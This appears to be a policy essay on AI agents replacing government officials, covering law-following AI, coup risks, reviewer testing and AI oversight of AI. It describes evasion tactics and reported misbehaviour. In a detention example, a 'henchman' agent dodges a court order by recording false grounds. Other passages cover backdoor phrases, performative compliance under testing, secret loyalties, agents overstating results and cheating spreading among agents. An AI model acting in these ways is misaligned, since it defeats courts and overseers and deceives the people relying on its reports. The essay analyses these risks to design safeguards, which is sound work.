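The reviewer also has to be good at the task, a condition the usual list omits. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI alone. A reviewer is therefore likely to help with questions such as whether someone had a good reason to miss an appointment, and to do harm by second-guessing a correct sum.

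### Testing the reviewers

An agency can find out whether its reviewers catch mistakes. The simplest measure is how often they overrule the software. But if they overrule only 2% of results, the software may be right nearly all the time, or the reviewers may be approving its mistakes.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests planting deliberate errors, much as shops use mystery customers. Suppose an agency slips 50 wrong results into the reviewers' work and they catch ten, or 20%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, overrule 2% of the software's results, and are right whenever they overrule, then the software's true error rate is 2% ÷ 0.20, or 10%. That leaves 8% of people with a wrong decision that a reviewer has approved. With only 50 planted errors the estimate is rough, and the software's true error rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

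The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. An agency that designs its own test will tend to plant mistakes it already knows about, such as a misplaced comma or a mismatched name. The Australian agencies would not have thought to plant an unlawful cancellation of a job seeker's benefit. An outside auditor with access to the files and the legislation would be more likely to choose errors that nobody in the agency expects.

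## AI agents in place of officials: the proposed safeguards

Even officials who are poor at spotting a machine's mistakes can protect the public by refusing an order, delaying it or telling outsiders about it. Governments are starting to give some of their work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks themselves as well as giving advice. An agent has no career, reputation or conscience to consider, so nobody should expect it to refuse an unlawful order unless its designers have trained it to.

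*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as "high-impact". The inventory covers every kind of AI, not just agents. Meanwhile, the government has been cutting its expert staff and making some career officials easier to dismiss.

### People who refuse, delay or leak

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former US Justice Department lawyer, argues that the main limit on a president's control of the government has been practical. One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. Some of them delay instructions or interpret them loosely, and many don't know what the president wants.

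AI could remove this limit. An agency could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo and recommendation against his likely preferences, even on subjects he has never thought about. Doing so would put the "unitary executive" theory into practice, which holds that the president must control everything the executive branch does. Rozenshtein points to an early step in 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email about their jobs.

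*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a 2026 Lawfare research agenda by legal scholars including Rozenshtein, explains why human officials sometimes resist orders. The law protects them from dismissal if they refuse to break it, and prosecutors under a later president could charge them if they comply. They also have moral and political commitments. Some talk to the press, which is how the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. A government would build its AI systems to keep secrets, so officials might give them the most controversial work.

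AI agents could also reduce the time courts have to intervene. American judges could protect foreign students in 2025 partly because the government could end a student's record in seconds but needed much longer to deport anyone. If agents arranged the arrest and the flight as well, a court might have only hours to act.

Matthew Tokson, another American law professor, makes a related argument about surveillance in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025). Watching a whole population used to require many people, any of whom might object, but a government using AI needs far fewer.

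Officials who objected to automated enforcement have had mixed results. David Mason objected to Robodebt's averaging, Sandra Palmen to the Dutch tax authority's treatment of parents, and Stephen Geskey to Michigan's automated fraud findings. None of them stopped the system, but inquiries and courts later used what they had written or said to establish what the agencies had known. If AI agents had done these officials' jobs without raising doubts, that evidence would not have existed.

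Resistance can also be illegitimate. Voters elect governments to change policy, and an official who quietly obstructs a lawful policy is hard to hold to account. The Lawfare agenda says its authors disagree about how far AI should go in government, and accepts that people can reasonably differ on how much bureaucratic friction is desirable. Safeguards should preserve officials' ability to refuse unlawful orders without protecting their ability to block lawful ones.

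### How full enforcement makes a law harsher

Officials also moderate the law by ignoring minor breaches. Rozenshtein argues that legislators set severe penalties assuming that prosecutors and agencies will concentrate on serious cases. If software detects and punishes every breach, the law becomes harsher than legislators intended, even though nobody has amended it.

Suppose the fine for a minor offence is $500 and officers catch one breach in 50. Each breach then costs the offender $10 on average, so someone who commits the offence once a month pays about $120 a year. If software catches every breach, the same person pays $6,000. Most people would probably start to comply, but anyone who could not comply would pay 50 times as much as before. To restore the old average cost per breach, the legislature would have to cut the fine to $10.

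The US Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Courts have accepted that agencies with limited resources must choose which cases to pursue. Rozenshtein expects a president to argue that AI has removed this excuse, and that full enforcement is therefore permitted and perhaps required. He gives the example of a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and sends immigration officers an instruction for each person.

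He acknowledges that full enforcement has the advantage of treating identical violations alike, which human officials often fail to do. The unfairness comes from applying penalties that legislators set when enforcement was patchy.

An agency could also detect every violation and then pursue only some of them. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that AI agents at the US tax authority could pick the president's opponents for audits without leaving any record of a decision to do so. American courts rarely review whom an agency chooses to pursue, and without such a record they would have even less to examine.

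### Law-following AI

A longer article by the same two lawyers and their colleagues, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025), proposes a substitute for the official who refuses illegal orders. It argues that an AI agent should serve its principal, the person or body it works for, only within the law, and that designers should train the agent to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out legal ones.

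They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and treats the law only as a source of risk. A henchman would avoid easily detected crimes, because these could get its principal into trouble, but it would break the law whenever the benefit to its principal outweighed the risk. A human official might hold back for fear of prison or a lawsuit, but these threats don't work on software.

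O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a prison to show that replacing officials with AI agents could also leave victims without a legal remedy. A warden punishes a prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, and the prisoner loses his sight. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and forges the same note, the prisoner has nobody to sue. The agent is not a legal person, the staff who withheld the medicine were deceived, and the state itself may be immune.

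Earlier proposals for law-abiding software assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, as Colorado's programmers did with the state's benefit rules. Current AI models can read statutes and judgments directly and reason about them. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose imposing legal duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them the rights of a person.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, observes that Spanish law already treats investment funds in a similar way. A fund is not a legal person, but it has its own assets, people can sue it, and a regulator must approve it before it operates. She considers the proposal legally feasible but has more doubts about the technology.

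O'Keefe and colleagues would not require an AI agent to obey every law. They give priority to constitutional law, criminal law and the basic rules on civil wrongs, and they accept that an agent may sometimes have to act when the law is uncertain. They think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest when the agents exercise government power. Congress could fund such agents only on the condition that they follow the law, so that an agency would have to pass a specified test before using one.

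### An order to continue forbidden detentions

Suppose an AI agent manages custody for an immigration agency. Every day it renews the detention of each person whose case is still open. A court forbids the agency from continuing to hold 40 people, but the head of the agency tells the agent to keep renewing their detention.

An AI henchman would weigh the benefit of obeying its principal against the risk that the court will hold the principal in contempt. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a court order does not change this calculation if the agent can find a way around it. The agent might record a different legal ground for each detention, or move the 40 people somewhere their lawyers can't easily find them.

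A law-following agent would refuse to renew the detentions and give the order as its reason. Before doing so, it would have to answer several questions, preferably without relying on its own agency for the answers:

| Question | Where the agent should look | Danger of relying on the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Is the order genuine and still in force? | The court's own records | An official could claim that a higher court has suspended it |
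| Does it cover this person? | The order and the original detention file | Someone could change the recorded ground for detention |
| Is there another lawful reason to hold them? | The statute and, if in doubt, the court | Agency lawyers could supply a convenient interpretation |

The effect of refusing depends on what happens when the agent does nothing. If each detention expires after 24 hours and the agent refuses to renew it, the 40 people must go free. If they stay locked up until somebody orders their release, refusing to renew achieves nothing, and the agent would need a duty to order their release itself. An agency that wanted to avoid the safeguard could design the process so that detention was the default.

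The head of the agency could also ask an employee to renew the detentions by hand. The agent's refusal would still be useful, because a named person would have to decide whether to defy the court, and a judge could punish that person for contempt. The agent should therefore record its refusal somewhere the agency cannot delete it, and preferably inform the court.

### Unjust laws and disputed ones

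A law-following agent offers no protection against a bad law. Russia's parliament authorised the travel bans that the electronic draft register imposes, so an agent designed to follow Russian law would enforce them. A human border officer might let a banned traveller through. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that in a democracy the law is a more legitimate guide for an agent than values chosen by an AI company. That is a good reason not to let companies decide everything, but the argument is much weaker where elections are not free. They do not rule out giving agents moral constraints as well.

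An agent that strictly follows every rule could also bring about the full enforcement that worries Rozenshtein. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants discussed this problem and earlier research on it. Automated checks of privacy compliance, for example, could enforce rules more aggressively than legislators ever expected. For many laws, perfect obedience is probably not the best level of obedience.

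The law is often unclear, and an agent that relies on its own reading might reach an eccentric conclusion and apply it to thousands of people. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to ignore improper influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon. Some legal limits on the government never come before a court, so the agent would have little basis for predicting how a court would apply them.

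The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows a further weakness in this approach. Until October 2019, the Council of State upheld the tax authority's all-or-nothing rule, so an agent that perfectly predicted the court's decisions would have kept reclaiming a whole year's allowance over small errors, just as officials did. An agent free to interpret the law itself might have noticed that a milder approach was possible, but it might also reject a settled interpretation that protected people.

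Hernandez Delgado objects that an agent might obey the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In the detention example, it could release the 40 people at the prison gate and detain them again under another section of the law. To recognise this as an evasion, the agent would have to understand what the court was trying to protect. That requires the kind of moral and social judgement that following the law was supposed to avoid relying on.

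### Who interprets the law for the agent

The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If agents accepted all of them, the president could authorise an unlawful detention by having a lawyer write a memo, but the president might argue that letting agents reject them takes away a power that Congress cannot remove. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this constitutional question open.

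If the courts have the final word, however, a single trial judge could change the behaviour of every government AI agent in the country. The article suggests sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. This would reduce the influence of one judge's unusual views, but it would take longer, and someone unlawfully detained should not have to wait. An agent could immediately obey a ruling as it applies to the people in the case, and wait for the panel before applying the same interpretation to everyone else.

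### Who verifies the training

These safeguards depend on the agent actually refusing unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI system will keep to the constraints its designers set. Even if an agent refuses all 1,000 unlawful orders in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would obey about 300 of every 100,000 such orders.

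That estimate holds only if the agent behaves the same way in use as in the test. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent learns to act lawfully only while someone is evaluating it. She cites experiments in which AI models recognised that they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility of a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches off the agent's legal constraints. A tester who did not know the phrase would almost certainly never type it.

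Hernandez Delgado recommends tests to catch agents that behave differently in different settings, followed by monitoring and limits on what an agent can do after deployment. The testers also need to be independent. If the agency or its supplier writes the test and reports the result, this is again self-validation, this time of the agent's lawfulness.

Some workshop participants also worried that imposing duties on agents would draw attention away from the companies that build them. An agent that breaks the law has no money of its own to pay damages. Under the Spanish model, it could have a separate fund for this purpose, but a company might then put in a small sum and treat it as the limit of its responsibility. Congress could avoid this by letting people sue the government directly for harm done by its agents, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for harm done by AI henchmen.

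### Preventing control by a small group

A law-following agent is meant to resist an unlawful order from above. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a more extreme danger. A leader who wants to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but if AI systems did their work, a small group could seize power by controlling those systems, either openly or through a secret loyalty built into them.

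The report recommends that AI companies and governments ban the use of AI to help with a coup, in the written principles that guide a model's behaviour and in government contracts. Several independent groups should test whether the models follow these principles, and auditors should check the models for secret loyalties. Companies also need strong security so that nobody can tamper with a model during training or steal a version without safeguards.

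Other recommendations would divide control. The military should buy AI systems from more than one supplier, and no single person should be able to direct enough of them to stage a coup. Companies should share information about what their models can do, so that a small group does not have exclusive access to the most powerful ones.

Using several suppliers creates more places where someone might plant a secret loyalty. But one compromised supplier would control only part of the system, and the other suppliers' agents could still refuse. This protection is much weaker if all the suppliers build on the same underlying model.

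These measures also suit ordinary enforcement. A tax authority would be harder to turn against the president's opponents if it used one supplier's agents to select people for audit and another's to review the selections.

### The case that AI makes government easier to check

Caputo makes the strong counterargument that human bureaucracies are already hard to inspect, since nobody can directly check whether an official's stated reason for a decision was the real one. Since the late nineteenth century, Congress has given complex problems to expert agencies whose work judges and legislators cannot easily follow. Courts have therefore tended to check whether agencies followed procedure by keeping a record, answering objections and giving reasons. These requirements have piled up until they too are hard to understand. A recent revision of an air-quality standard took three years, drew 700,000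 comments and changed a single number.

AI could make such material much easier to understand. Congressional staff could ask it which assumptions an agency's cost estimate depends on and how different assumptions would change the result. Someone whose disability claim failed could receive an explanation of what evidence was missing instead of a form letter. Courts could examine the substance of a technical decision more closely. Caputo thinks AI is most promising for routine decisions that apply fairly clear rules to many people, and that it should not settle conflicts between values.

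He also points out that mistakes may be easier to correct in a shared system. When a court overturns a decision by one of several thousand officials, the others may carry on as before, but a correction to software they all use affects every later case.

Robodebt is a good test of these claims. Centrelink's appeals branch could not keep up with the tribunal's decisions. A language model could have read them all and flagged any that cast doubt on a whole programme, such as Terry Carney's first ruling. It could also have found the hundreds of others that rejected averaging.

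But the tribunal did not publish its rulings, so only people with access to them could have used such a tool. A warning might not have changed anything either, since officials carried on with the scheme after receiving legal advice against it. AI can help overseers who lack time or expertise, but it cannot make an agency hand over its files or, as Caputo concedes of Congress, make a legislature care about what is in them.

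He also proposes changes to the law. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update in effect changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to follow a formal procedure. Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its AI against set standards, rather than because of its expertise.

*Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a case that shows why the dossier could matter. A young woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities had her Medicaid funding cut from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret algorithm, and she could no longer stay in her family home. A court ruled in her favour because the contractor had not revealed what factors the algorithm used or explained her result. With a dossier, she could have seen at least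 some of this information before going to court.

The rule about updates would have applied when Colorado's programmers altered the state's benefit rules. It would have missed the Australian job-seeker penalties, because Parliament changed the law but the software stayed the same. A better rule would also require a review whenever the relevant statute changes.

The value of the audits depends on who conducts them, because an agency that chose its own auditor and test could earn the court's deference with evidence it had produced itself. Caputo recognises related dangers in the tools that explain decisions to the public. An agency could design them to favour its own proposals, and a supplier could gain power over an agency that depended on its software. He recommends audit rights, the ability to change suppliers and more technical expertise inside government.

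### AI that reports on AI

Because agents may soon do more work than people can check, O'Keefe and colleagues expect governments to need trusted AI systems to monitor less trusted ones. The Lawfare agenda asks whether government AI could alert Congress to abuses, send committees regular updates or comply automatically with their demands for documents. Such an agent would replace the official who leaks, but could report to a designated committee instead of the press.

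An agent's account of its own work is weak evidence. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that two models overstated their results when writing up their attempts to invent a training method. Adding a second agent from the same team is not enough either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid found that 94% of agents that rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted.

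The risk of shared flaws is a good reason to separate the system that decides from the system that reviews. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewing agent catches 80% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 20 wrong decisions remain. If the two agents share a flaw that hides half of the errors from the reviewer, it catches only 40 and might approve the other 60 with complete confidence.

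Using a different model from a different supplier for the reviewing agent would make shared flaws less likely, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. The reviewer should also see the original evidence. If it receives only the first agent's summary, it can check whether the decision follows from the summary but not whether the summary is true. The two agents should be able to communicate only through a record that people can read. People would still need to investigate a random sample of cases from scratch to estimate how often both agents are wrong.

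The reviewer's independence also depends on who the reviewer answers to. Rozenshtein suggests an inspector general for AI with technical staff and access to secret systems. But President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in 2025, and this one could be dismissed too. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended the 90-year-old doctrine that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president, as Caputo reports. A reviewer who answered to Congress or the courts would be safer from dismissal, although the president could still try to withhold the data.

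Even a legislature may lack the legal right to receive a report. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. They examined oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that at most one can currently receive such a notice lawfully. In several countries, the law that gives a committee access to secret material also bars it from examining particular ongoing operations. Such laws could also stop a committee from receiving an AI agent's report of unlawful surveillance in a secret programme, so legislators would have to change them before relying on such reports.

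### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

The company that supplies an AI system can also refuse to let a government use it for certain purposes. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products it regards as a security threat.

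Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court accepted this argument and upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

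The two rulings concern different laws, so one does not automatically cancel the other. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

A supplier's refusal could be a stronger check than an official's, because a government can replace one reluctant analyst by the next morning but may need months to replace a leading AI model. A company can also negotiate limits before a system is in use and has harmed anyone. The Lawfare agenda lists government attempts to make AI companies remove safeguards among the reasons to worry about the rule of law.

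The government also has a serious argument for its position. Nobody elected Anthropic, and the control over a model that lets the company block mass surveillance could also let it block a lawful military operation. A court cannot remove this risk without weakening the check on surveillance.

The check also works only while the government has no good alternative. Another supplier may accept the contract without conditions, and some models are free to download. Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not have stopped the government from using Llama to sort employees' emails, because anyone can run that model on their own computers. Congress could ban the use of AI for mass surveillance. The ban would apply to any model the government used, and elected legislators would have set the limit.
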